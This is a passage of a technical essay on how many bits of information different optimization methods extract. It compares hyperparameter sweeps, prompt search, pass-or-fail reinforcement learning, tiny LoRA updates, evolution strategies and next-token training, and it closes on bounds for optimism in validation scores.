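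The size of the effect is uncertain. The four-part search ended with a harness identical to the original empty one, yet that harness scored 65.7% on a retest, and the empty harness scored 67.2% in another set of runs. Scores for identical text can therefore differ by three points. Tuning the control rules with 64 rollouts gave a smaller gain of 8.2 points, and a run in the other set gave 5.2 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, tuning the control rules did not help even with the full budget. Control rules were the most promising part in every ALFWorld comparison, but one small model and two benchmarks are too few to show that a harness's value usually comes from one part.

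### How much the scores can add

An adaptive search can exert much more optimization pressure than best-of-*N* with the same number of trials, because each score can influence every later candidate. The number of possible score sequences limits this pressure.

Suppose a search scores *T* candidates, and each score has *k* possible values. If all of the search's random choices are fixed in advance, its behaviour depends only on the scores. There are *k* possible score histories after one score, *k*² after two, and *k*ᵀ after *T*. Each complete history leads to one final configuration.

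Now run the same search with fake scores, each drawn at random from the *k* possible values. Any particular history comes up with probability 1/*k*ᵀ. Let *S* be any set of configurations, such as all those that contain a planner. If no history leads to *S*, neither the real nor the fake search can end there. If at least one does, the fake search ends in *S* with probability at least 1/*k*ᵀ, while the probability for the real search is at most 1. Either way,

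Pr(result in *S* with real scores) ≤ *k*ᵀ × Pr(result in *S* with random scores).

The inequality still holds after averaging over all possible lists of random choices, so the max-divergence between the real search and its random-score version is at most *T* log₂ *k* bits. This bound applies to any rule for choosing candidates, whether or not the scores are noisy.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses the same kind of counting to study analysts who repeatedly consult one dataset. If *b* bits can describe all the earlier results, the analyst can have followed at most 2ᵇ paths, so the chance of a misleading final result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. The survey *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) gives the corresponding rule for finding an optimum. If each evaluation has *k* possible results,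 it supplies at most log₂ *k* bits, so locating one optimum among *M* possibilities takes at least roughly log *M* / log *k* evaluations.

The random-score search uses the same proposer, so it may already return planners fairly often. If it returns one in a tenth of its runs, the real scores need to add only about 3.3 bits for the search to return a planner every time. The bound assumes that scores are the only feedback, so it does not apply to GEPA, whose proposer also reads records of earlier runs.

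Many loops use only part of the information in each score. Best-of-*N* uses the scores only to pick one of *N* candidates, so the factor is *N* rather than *k*ᴺ. A hill-climbing search that only checks whether each new candidate beats the current best gets at most one bit per trial, however many decimal places the score has.

The counting bound limits the probability of success, but not the size of the resulting effect. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical mechanism that copies a message of any length into the world if the sender first enters the right key. Someone who knows the key can control thousands of bits of output. This doesn't violate the bound, because if the key is a single bit, a blind guess works half the time, and learning the key only doubles the chance of success. The large effect comes from the copying mechanism,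 which, as the post acknowledges, must already be in place.

### Twenty switches and two metrics

The bound limits how much information scores can supply, but the actual amount depends on the metric. For example, a pipeline might have twenty on/off switches, giving 2²⁰ (about a million) configurations, exactly one of which is best.

Suppose first that each switch has one better position, which adds a fixed amount to the score however the other switches are set. A search can score any starting configuration, flip one switch, keep the change if the score rises, and move on to the next switch. After 21 noiseless evaluations, it has found the best of the million configurations. This works even if the sizes of the switches' contributions are unknown.

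Scores with more possible values can make the search even faster. Suppose the correct positions of the 20 switches are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 points and so on, and the search knows how many points each switch is worth. Every configuration then has a different score, so the first score reveals which switches are wrong, and the second evaluation can test the optimum. The first score supplies all 20 bits, the most that the counting bound allows for a score with 2²⁰ possible values.

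Now suppose the score is 1 for the exact combination and 0 for everything else. Computer scientists call this a needle problem. A score of 0 rules out only the configuration just tried, so adapting to the scores does not help. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* gives (*M* + 1)/2 as the lowest possible average number of evaluations needed to find the combination among *M* configurations, or about 524,000 here. After 21 evaluations, the chance of having found it is about 1 in 50,000.

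The counting bound does not rule out success on the needle problem. With two possible scores, it allows one bit per evaluation, or 21 bits over 21 evaluations. But the first score will almost certainly be 0, which provides only about a millionth of a bit. A high bound is therefore not evidence that a search can find a particular design.

A search can succeed even when the switches are not independent. Suppose they come in a known order, and the score is the number of correct switches before the first wrong one. The twentieth switch then has no effect until the other nineteen are right. A search can still find the optimum in about ten evaluations on average. It starts from a random configuration, uses the score to find the first wrong switch, flips it, and repeats. About half of the twenty switches are right by chance, so only about ten need flipping. Unlike in the needle problem, partial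 progress raises the score. Similarly, an outer loop may need only a modest number of evaluations to build a complex mechanism if each part improves the score as it is added. If the parts help only when all of them are present, the loop has to find the whole combination by chance.

### Noisy scores

Real validation scores are less informative than the scores in these examples. A score on 500 right-or-wrong questions has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most about 9 bits (log₂ 501). But if a pipeline would answer 72% of all such questions correctly, its score on a random 500 has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so one pipeline can easily score a point or two above another by luck.

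Suppose that the candidates' true accuracies follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard formula for the information in a noisy measurement then gives

½ log₂(1 + 3²/2²) ≈ 0.85 bits

about a candidate's true accuracy. A hundred such scores supply at most about 85 bits, and usually fewer, since similar candidates have similar accuracies and later scores partly repeat what earlier ones showed.

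If a pipeline always gives the same answers, its score on a fixed set of 500 questions is exactly repeatable, so the other eight bits in each score are not necessarily random. A search can select candidates using small differences in score, but most of these differences reflect which questions happen to suit which candidate. The 9-bit limit therefore applies to selection in any direction, including toward quirks of the validation set, while the 0.85-bit estimate applies only to information about true accuracy. That estimate is an average, like the KL divergence, so it does not rule out rare outcomes.

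The table compares what 100 trials can supply.

| Method of counting | Bits from 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Adaptive search using the full 500-question score | at most 897 |
| Adaptive search that only checks whether each candidate beats the best so far | at most 100 |
| Information about true accuracy, with the noise above | about 85 |
| Best-of-100 (max-divergence) | at most 6.6 |

The ten-hyperparameter sweep has a capacity of 40 bits. In principle, 100 noisy scores could be enough to determine every setting, so capacity is the tighter limit on an ideal adaptive search. Best-of-100 gets at most 6.6 of the 40 bits. The 500-token prompt has a capacity of roughly 1,600 bits, so even the 897-bit limit is too low to determine all of the wording, and the proposer has to supply the rest.

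Noise can make a simple search fail well before it reaches these limits. If each correct position of the twenty independent switches adds one point of accuracy, and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 2.8 points. A comparison then identifies the better position only 64% of the time, so a search that makes one comparison per switch gets about 13 of the 20 right, compared with 10 by guessing. Getting each switch right 95% of the time would take almost 11,000 questions per score. Using the same questions for both configurations can considerably reduce the standard error of the difference and the number of questions needed, because some of the noise affects both scores equally and cancels out.

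Developers can also spread the same number of graded answers over more candidates. Testing 100 candidates on 500 questions each takes 50,000 graded answers, which supply up to 85 bits by the formula above. With 1,000 candidates and 50 questions each, the total is up to 146 bits, and no division of the 50,000 answers gives more than about 162. Each graded answer therefore supplies at most about 0.003 bits when the candidates' accuracies vary by 3 points. Testing more candidates on fewer questions each helps mainly if the search can pool evidence from similar candidates, because a search that simply keeps the top scorer may choose mostly by luck.

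Very small samples can be almost useless as a guide to overall quality. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026), in *AdaGEPA*, examined 458 prompt revisions that had beaten their predecessors on three examples. On the full validation set, 233 did better than the prompt they came from, 171 did worse and 54 did the same. Among these revisions, the gain on the three examples had a correlation of only 0.076 with the gain on the full set, so a larger gain barely helped predict which revisions would do better there. The analysis understates the value of the three-example test because it leaves out every revision that failed the test.

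Scores from training sweeps can be more precise. In the image-classification experiment by Lourie and colleagues, retraining the same configuration usually changed the error rate by only about 0.12 points. If the configurations' average results varied by 3 points, each trial could provide up to about 4.6 bits if this were the only noise. However, each trial requires a full training run, so developers can run fewer of them.

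### Budgets in 2025 and 2026

Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 configurations in each of their three cases, an unusually thorough sweep intended to map the effects of the settings. Keeping the best of 1,024 random configurations applies at most 10 bits of optimization pressure. They repeated the analysis with 48 trials from each case to show how researchers might use the theory with a smaller budget. Keeping the best of 48 applies at most 5.6 bits. Both figures are well below the 20 to 32 bits of nominal capacity in five to eight settings at four bits each.

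Choosing among finished models involves even fewer options. The 2025 retrieval pipeline described earlier had four language models and two embedding models to choose from, which makes eight combinations, or three bits. More test questions can make the choice more reliable, but the maximum is still three bits.

Papers on prompt search often give budgets in rollouts. Nguyen and colleagues used between 32 and 120 per search. The main experiments in *AdaGEPA* used between 560 and 1,424, depending on the task. In three studies on a dialogue benchmark, Chen and colleagues also doubled the budget of standard GEPA from 560 to 1,120 rollouts, which raised its average score on new dialogues by 1.4, 4.0 and 3.2 points. These gains are useful but modest, and they come from a method whose proposer receives more than the scores.

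*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates writing prompts from validating them, which makes it easier to tell how much the validation scores contribute. The method first builds a pool of 100 prompts. A language model reads a prompt's mistakes on training questions and writes a revision, which enters the pool if it beats the original on three of those questions. The method then scores 20 prompts from the pool on the full validation set and keeps the best. On most of the benchmarks the validation set had 300 questions, so scoring the 20 prompts took 6,000 graded answers. GEPA had a budget of 30 full validations, or 9,000 graded answers.

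The experiment compared two ways of picking the 20 prompts. The first took the original prompt and 19 others at random, so the validation stage was a best-of-20 choice, worth at most 4.3 bits. The second, adaptive version picked five prompts at random, then trained a small neural network on the scores so far and picked the other 15 using the network's predictions and a preference for unfamiliar prompts. The counting bound allows this version up to about 165 bits on a benchmark with 300 right-or-wrong questions. Yet across ten combinations of model and benchmark, each version won five times. The adaptive version's average score was higher by 0.5 points with one model and 0.8 with the other, but with at most 300 test questions per benchmark, such differences could easily be luck. At this budget, the experiment detected little benefit from adapting.

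Even so, the random version raised one model's accuracy on HotpotQA, the multi-step question benchmark, from 40.7% to 51.9%. If the true accuracies of the prompts in the pool had a standard deviation of 3 points, choosing the truly best of 20 prompts would beat the pool's average by about 5.6 points. At least half of the 11.2-point gain would then have come from the pool, which the language model had written and screened before the first full validation.

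## Gradient training measured on the same scale

Gradient training gets a derivative for every weight each time it processes a batch of examples, whereas an outer loop gets one number each time it scores a configuration. The standard algorithm, backpropagation, computes the derivatives by running the model forward on the batch and then working backward through its layers. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a gradient takes about as much computation as three forward passes, whether the model has a thousand weights or seven billion.

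A search that uses only scores could estimate the gradient by changing each weight slightly in turn and scoring the model again each time. For a model with seven billion weights, choosing the direction of a single step would take seven billion evaluations.

### The cost of seeing only scores

Better score-only methods change all the adjustable quantities at once. In *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2014) analysed a method that picks a random direction at each step and scores the current point and another slightly further along that direction, using the same sample of data. It then moves along the direction in proportion to the difference between the scores. Each move reflects the slope in only one direction, but the average over all random directions is the true gradient. The individual estimates are noisy, and with *d* adjustable quantities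 their squared length is on average *d* times that of the true gradient.

The table lists how many steps different methods need to bring a convex (bowl-shaped) objective within ε of its lowest value. It leaves out constant factors and assumes a search region of radius 1 and a slope of at most 1.

| Feedback at each step | Steps needed | 10 quantities, ε = 0.1 | 7 billion quantities, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
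| Full gradient | 1/ε² | 100 | 100 |
| Two scores on the same data | *d*/ε² | 1,000 | 700 billion |
| One noisy score | at least *d*²/ε² | 10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using paired scores can improve on *d*/ε² by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems of this kind. Pairing helps because the shared noise cancels, as it does when two configurations are tested on the same questions. A method that scores about *d* points at every step can match the gradient method's number of steps, but it still needs *d* times as many evaluations.

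The penalty is modest for a sweep over ten settings but, at least in the worst case, makes score-only search impractical for the billions of weights that gradient training sets.

Noise might seem to be the real culprit. In the earlier puzzle with switches worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, a single exact score revealed all twenty settings, because one number can have many digits. Until 2026, nobody had ruled out that randomized searches with exact scores could avoid the factor of *d* in a similar way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*, proved that they cannot. Up to a logarithmic factor, even the best adaptive search needs at least

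*d* × min(*d*, 1/ε²)

exact scores on the hardest convex objectives. At moderate accuracy this is *d*/ε², the same penalty as with noisy pairs, and at very high accuracy it levels off at about *d*². The proof hides *k* random vectors and makes the objective the largest of *k* linear functions built from them. A good answer has to point away from the sum of the hidden vectors, and each score improves the best possible estimate of that sum only slightly.

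Neural network losses are not convex, so a more realistic aim is to reach a point where the slope is at most ε. With noisy gradients, this takes about 1/ε⁴ steps in the worst case. Xia and Yuan (2026) proved in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* that a search that uses only scores needs about *d*/ε⁴ of them on the hardest objectives, where *d* is the dimension. The search cannot avoid the factor of *d* by learning once which directions matter and reusing that knowledge in every later step. The objectives they built have a long chain of stages, each with its own hidden direction, and finding one direction does not help with the next.

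All of these lower bounds describe worst cases, in which very many directions matter. Real tuning problems often have a low effective dimension, as the sweeps by Lourie and colleagues showed, and the penalty for a score-only search may then be closer to the number of directions that affect the score.

### What next-token training stores

To estimate how many bits training absorbs, it is more useful to measure how much information the finished weights hold about the training data than to count steps or the raw bits in the gradients. At 16 bits per number, one gradient for seven billion weights contains 112 billion bits, but much of that is noise or repeats earlier gradients.

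Language models get most of their training by predicting text. The training program shows the model a passage and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model can store this way by training models on uniformly random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. As the datasets grew, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. The experiments covered hundreds of models, ranging from 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights. At the same rate, a model with seven billion weights would hold about 25 billion bits, or 3 gigabytes.

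This figure belongs on the KL scale because the number of bits that the weights hold about their dataset equals an average KL divergence. When the same training program is run on many datasets, the divergence compares the weights from each dataset with the mixture of weights from all of them. The baseline is therefore the same training on other data.

Other experiments give lower figures. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) describes work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the evidence as 2 to 4 bits per weight. Across all of these results, a model with seven billion weights would store 7 to 28 billion bits.

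If the average token carries 3 bits that the model could not predict, a trillion tokens of text carry 3 trillion bits, over 100 times what the model could store. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they reach capacity, then memorize less of each example as they begin to generalize.

The 25 billion bits are therefore an estimate of storage, and a model trained on real text probably uses much of it for facts. The capacity measurements do not separate facts from machinery such as a planner. But if only one part in 100,000 went into machinery, that would still be 250,000 bits, thousands of times the capacity of a ten-setting sweep.

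### Pass or fail

Reinforcement learning on outcomes also adjusts weights with gradients, but it receives much less information. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and the training step makes successful attempts more probable and unsuccessful ones less probable. The derivatives in this step describe how each weight affects the probability of the model's own output. Computing them doesn't require knowing whether the answer was right, so what the model learns about success comes from the rewards.

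*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to bound how much such training can learn. If the reward is pass or fail, the rewards from *k* attempts at a prompt carry at most *k* bits. A run with 3,000 prompts and eight attempts at each has 24,000 rollouts, so its rewards carry at most 24,000 bits. The earlier bound on adaptive search gives the same figure when each score has two possible values.

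The average is lower when the model usually passes or usually fails, because the result is more predictable. At a pass rate of 76%, each reward carries at most 0.80 bits on average. This limit falls to 0.44 bits at 91%, and to zero for a problem the model always solves.

Reinforcement learning still gets a richer signal than an outer loop does. Suppose a program grades 500 answers. An outer loop keeps only the total grade, which carries at most 9 bits. Reinforcement learning keeps the grade for each answer, which gives it up to 500 bits, and uses the gradient to turn each grade into a contribution to the update of every weight.

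Training on pass-or-fail grades provides far less information per token than next-token training. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token passage provides 3,000 bits, while a 1,000-token attempt that a program grades pass or fail provides at most one bit.

### The 13-parameter study

If outcome rewards carry so little information, a small change to the model might be enough to store what it learns from them. Morris and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of parameters that training could change. The usual starting point is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on for each weight matrix. Even its smallest version trains about 3 million parameters in a model with 8 billion weights.

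Their method, TinyLoRA, goes much further. It first finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix *W*, using a standard decomposition into three matrices *U*, Σ and *V*, and keeps these fixed. The new matrix is

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ.

The *P* matrices are small, random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ. Many weight matrices can share the same numbers, so a single trained number can alter the whole model. Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

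The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. The model made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes through the data, or 90,000 attempts in total. An attempt earned a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the correct answer. The training algorithm was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. In an outer loop, the researchers tried seven learning rates for each size of update and kept the one with the best average over three random seeds, a choice of at most 2.8 bits.

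Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the validation problems from 76% to 91% with 13 trained numbers and to 95% with 120. Training a single number added about 4 points. Supervised training, which uses written solutions instead of the model's own attempts, reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details that don help solve the problem, and that supervised training can't separate these from the details that do. Rewards identify the features that correlate with success, so a small update can concentrate on those.

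The 15-point gain may overstate how much the model learned about mathematics. Elsewhere, the paper reports a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, a figure taken from earlier work. From that baseline, training 13 numbers added only 3.6 points. The large gap between the two scores for the same model suggests that details such as the prompt or the answer format matter a lot, and some of the training may have gone into adapting to them.

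Harder tests give stronger evidence. Training on 8,523 difficult problems raised the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1% when only 13 numbers were trained, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% with all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore gave about two-thirds of the full gain. In a model with three billion weights, training 16 numbers gave less than a third of the full gain. Larger models needed smaller updates throughout the study.

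Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters and reached 85% on GSM8K with 500. Morris and colleagues warn that Qwen's original training data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the models' weights already contained the necessary knowledge and that training only had to change the style of the solutions, for example by making them longer. All their experiments were on mathematics.

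An update of 208 bits has about five times the capacity of the ten-setting sweep and an eighth of the estimated capacity of a 500-token prompt. The rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so the update's size was the tighter limit. The update is also small enough for an outer loop to search. With 13 adjustable numbers, the worst-case penalty for using only paired scores is a factor of about 13 on convex problems, rather than seven billion. Morris and colleagues used gradients throughout, so it is still unknown whether an outer loop would find an equally good update.

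### Small updates and how to find them

A small update also offers some protection against overfitting, because it has no room to memorize thousands of training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this idea into a guarantee. Suppose the update takes *C* bits to write down, and the model makes *n* attempts at each of *m* training problems. Then, except with probability δ, its accuracy on new problems from the same source is at least its accuracy on the training problems minus

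(1 + 1/√*n*) × √[(*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*m*].

For a 6,000-bit update with 450,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and δ = 5%, the penalty is 7.7 percentage points. For a 25-billion-bit update, the formula gives a penalty far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Zhu and colleagues trained a "teacher" from Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with an ordinary LoRA add-on. They then trained a TinyLoRA "student" to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student had written, and rounded each trained number to one of five values. The students kept 84% to 97% of the teachers' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, and their updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teachers'. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the students' actual accuracy.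 In three of the four areas, the penalty for the size of the update was 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to several thousand bits by the formula above.

A result that takes few bits to write down may take a lot of search to find. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small add-on by reinforcement learning without the teacher, they got lower training rewards and a guarantee about 15 points weaker. The guarantee depends only on the final update, so they could use a much larger update during the search without weakening the guarantee.

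The supervised models in the 13-parameter study may have done poorly more because the text was unfamiliar than because it carried too much information. A student also receives detailed information about every token, yet it learns well with a tiny add-on. One difference is that the student learns from text it wrote itself, while the supervised models learned from solutions written elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might change if supervised training used the model's own outputs.

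Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, measured how reinforcement learning changed models' output rather than their weights. They used 500 mathematics problems to compare four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. At each token of the base model's answer, they checked which token the trained version would have chosen. The trained version chose a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and one outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12%. Most disagreements came where the base model was uncertain.

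They then let the base model write answers but substituted the trained version's token wherever the two disagreed. This recovered the full gain in accuracy, which is unsurprising because both models always chose their most probable token, so the procedure almost exactly reproduces the trained version's own answers. A more informative test used the trained version's token only where the base model's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. Accuracy matched the trained version's for one pair of models, came close for another, and improved substantially for the other two.

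A LoRA add-on with less than 0.5% as many weights as the base model could also reproduce the gains after training on 100 problems. But for a model with seven billion weights, even 0.27% is about 19 million weights. This is a much looser limit on what reinforcement learning taught the model than Zhu and colleagues' several thousand bits.

### Tuning billions of weights with scores alone

Evolution strategies are a test of how much the lack of gradients matters, because they adjust a model's weights, as gradient training does, but use only scores. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a program makes 30 copies of a language model and adds different random noise to all the weights of each copy. Every copy answers a set of training questions, and the program rescales the copies' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies each copy's noise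 by its rescaled score, averages the results, and adds that average, times a learning rate, to the original model's weights. This moves the weights toward the noise of copies that scored above average and away from the noise of copies that scored below it.

Qiu and colleagues tested seven models with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Evolution strategies raised the largest Qwen model's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for PPO and 54.2% for the better of two GRPO settings, both reinforcement learning methods. Averaged over all seven models, evolution strategies gained 36.4 points, PPO 17.9 and GRPO about 21. All methods had the same number of training evaluations, but reinforcement learning had an advantage in tuning because the researchers searched for good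 settings for each of its runs and used one fixed set for evolution strategies.

Earlier projects had used populations of 10,000 or more on models with at most a few million weights. Success with only 30 copies and billions of weights seems to contradict the worst-case penalty for working without gradients. Qiu and colleagues suggested that the effective dimension might be low, but left the question open.

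In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that during most of their training runs on Sudoku and Countdown, all 30 noisy copies did worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. A search that replaced the original only when a copy beat it would have stopped.

Their explanation starts with the geometry of random noise. In billions of dimensions, all random changes have almost exactly the same length, so they do roughly the same general damage. But some copies happen to move further in a useful direction than others, and their relative scores partly reflect this. Averaging over the copies keeps the useful part and shrinks the rest by a factor of √*N*, where *N* is the size of the population. With a population of 30, a model with seven billion weights still moves about √(7 billion/30) ≈ 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each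 unit in the useful one. It can tolerate this because most directions barely affect its performance.

In a simplified form that leaves out errors in the scores and distortion from large perturbations, their formula for the expected gain from one update is

α‖*g*‖ − α² tr(*Q*) / 2*N*.

Here α is the learning rate, ‖*g*‖ is the length of the gradient, and tr(*Q*) is the total curvature of the objective, summed over all directions. The second term is the damage from the remaining noise. It depends on the total curvature, so adding weights that hardly affect performance does not increase the damage.

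The formula connects the surprising results with the worst-case theory. With the best learning rate, a population of *N* gains *N*‖*g*‖²/2tr(*Q*). The best step along the exact gradient gains ‖*g*‖²/2λ, where λ is the curvature in that direction. The population therefore achieves *N*λ/tr(*Q*) of the gradient's gain, as long as this fraction is well below one. If all *d* directions curve equally, the fraction is *N*/*d*, which is the factor-of-*d* penalty again. If only 300 directions curve noticeably, and all to the same degree, a population of 30 achieves about a tenth of the gradient's gain, however many weights the model has. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) cites work by Liang and colleagues showing that curvature during fine-tuning is concentrated in relatively few directions.

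Dailey and colleagues also tried a version closer to best-of-*N*. This version moved the original a small distance toward the best of the 30 copies. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average, which uses all 30 scores.

Even the weighted average is based on little information. One run made 500 updates with 30 copies each, which produced 15,000 scores. If a program grades each of the 800 training problems right or wrong, each score carries at most 9.6 bits, and the whole run yields at most about 145,000 bits. That is 0.00002 bits per weight, so almost all of the movement in the weights must be random.

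### Drift

Hoy and colleagues measured this random movement in Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. When they trained a separate model for each task, evolution strategies beat GRPO on three tasks after 100 updates and on all four after 300. But evolution strategies also moved the weights much further. When the researchers trained one model on the four tasks in sequence, evolution strategies moved its weights 87 to 107 times as far in total as GRPO did.

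A random walk predicts a distance of α√(*dT*/*N*) after *T* updates. With a learning rate α of 0.00075, *d* = four billion weights and *N* = 30 copies, this gives 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0.

The drift has side effects. After all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. Scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with evolution strategies and fell 1.3 points with GRPO. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, the model also became clearly worse at tasks it had learned earlier. Hoy and colleagues mention a study by Abdi and colleagues that found substantial forgetting in smaller models too.

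Qiu and colleagues had reported a more favourable result for evolution strategies, which achieved about the same reward as GRPO with half the KL divergence from the original model when training it to give short answers. Hoy and colleagues also found a slightly lower divergence with evolution strategies on their first task. But evolution strategies can keep a model close to the original on the training task and still shift it more than GRPO does on other tasks. In Hoy and colleagues' experiments, later training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and only 0.01 with GRPO, though the size of these shifts varied a lot between random seeds.

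Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HYPER-ES*, go further, calling the direct use of evolution strategies on large language models "ineffective and unstable". They prove that random changes become almost perpendicular to the useful direction as the number of weights grows, and that the irrelevant movement then accumulates. The first result agrees with the ratio of 15,000 to 1 that Dailey and colleagues calculated. But the proof of the second assumes that the useful part of each update is negligible, which is the point in dispute. If the useful direction stays roughly the same, useful movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, while random movement grows only with the square root of that number. After 100 updates, the ratio would fall to about 1,500 to 1. Qiu, Hoy and colleagues measured gains in accuracy, which shows that the useful part can be large enough to improve a model,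 although the drift also occurs and gets worse with longer training.

Gu and colleagues combine gradient training with outer search. They do up to ten short reinforcement learning runs of seven gradient steps each, so the evolution strategy that follows only has to find a good way to combine the resulting changes. For their smallest model, this means searching over 960 numbers, with candidates scored on 600 validation questions. The combined method beat ordinary GRPO by about 1% while using 10% fewer gradient updates.

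All the language models in these experiments had already gone through next-token training. Dailey and colleagues trained one network from random weights with an evolution strategy, but it had only 60,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. The results show that scores alone can adjust a capable model with billions of weights, but leave open whether scores alone could build one.

### From three bits to 25 billion

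The table below compares the main methods. Ceilings come from counting possibilities, while estimates rely on measurements or assumptions. An evaluation is one score on 500 right-or-wrong questions for the three outer loops, one graded attempt for reinforcement learning, and one token for next-token training. The totals for the outer loops and reinforcement learning limit the max-divergence, while the next-token total is an average, like the KL divergence. The 208-bit figure treats all values of the 13 trained numbers as equally likely before training.

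The table's figures for the sweep and the prompt search are for best-of-*N* selection. Adaptive versions could reach higher maximums of 40 bits for the sweep and about 180 for the prompt search. In ratio terms, reinforcement learning on outcomes is closer to a hyperparameter sweep than to next-token training. By the table's figures, the total for reinforcement learning is at most about 14,000 times that of the sweep, while the total for next-token training is about 280,000 times that of reinforcement learning.

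| Method and example | Capacity | Information per evaluation | Typical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter sweep: ten settings, best of 100 trials | 40 bits (estimate) | 9 bits (ceiling), of which 0.85 concern true accuracy (estimate) | 6.6 bits (ceiling) |
| Prompt search: 500 tokens, best of 20 prompts | 1,600 bits (estimate) | 9 bits (ceiling), of which 0.85 concern true accuracy (estimate) | 4.3 bits (ceiling) |
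| Model selection: eight combinations | 3 bits (ceiling) | 9 bits (ceiling), of which 0.85 concern true accuracy (estimate) | 3 bits (ceiling) |
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning: seven billion weights, 90,000 rollouts | 25 billion bits for all weights (estimate); 208 bits for 13 trained numbers (ceiling) | 1 bit (ceiling) | 90,000 bits for all weights (ceiling); 208 bits for 13 trained numbers (ceiling) |
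| Next-token training: seven billion weights, one trillion tokens | 25 billion bits (estimate) | 3 bits (estimate) | 25 billion bits (estimate) |

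## What selection does to a validation metric

In statistics, optimism is the part of a winner's validation score that comes from luck and disappears on fresh questions. It offers another way to gauge selection, because a search can exploit a validation set's quirks only if its choices depend on them, and the stronger that dependence, the larger the optimism can be.

In the earlier example of noisy scores, the candidates' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 3 points and each score had a standard error of 2. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points, and the best of 100 candidates scores about 9 points above average. On average, 9/13 of that lead (6.3 points) reflects higher true accuracy, and the other 4/13 (2.8 points) disappears on fresh questions. If all 100 candidates were equally good, luck alone would still put the winner about 5 points above average.

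### A limit on luck

The mutual information *I* between the validation questions and the search's final choice measures how much each reveals about the other. For scores between 0 and 1 on *n* independent questions,

average optimism ≤ √(*I* / 2*n*),

with *I* in nats. A choice among 100 candidates carries at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats. With 500 questions, the average optimism is therefore at most √(4.6/1,000) = 0.068, or 6.8 points.

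The proof starts with a candidate that somebody picks without looking at the questions. Let *e* be its score minus its true accuracy. Because the score averages *n* independent results between 0 and 1, the average of exp(λ*e*) is at most exp(λ²/8*n*) for any positive λ. If the choice instead depends on the questions, a standard inequality limits the average of λ*e* to *I* plus the logarithm of that exponential average. Dividing by λ gives

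average of *e* ≤ *I*/λ + λ/8*n*.

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(8*nI*), where it equals √(*I*/2*n*).

Russo and Zou proved a general form of this bound that also covers adaptive search. Their work is in the same line of research as that of Dwork and colleagues on analysts who repeatedly consult one dataset. The table applies their bound to the searches discussed earlier, each with 500 right-or-wrong validation questions.

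| Search | Information (at most) | Average optimism (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice among eight model combinations | 3 bits | 4.6 points |
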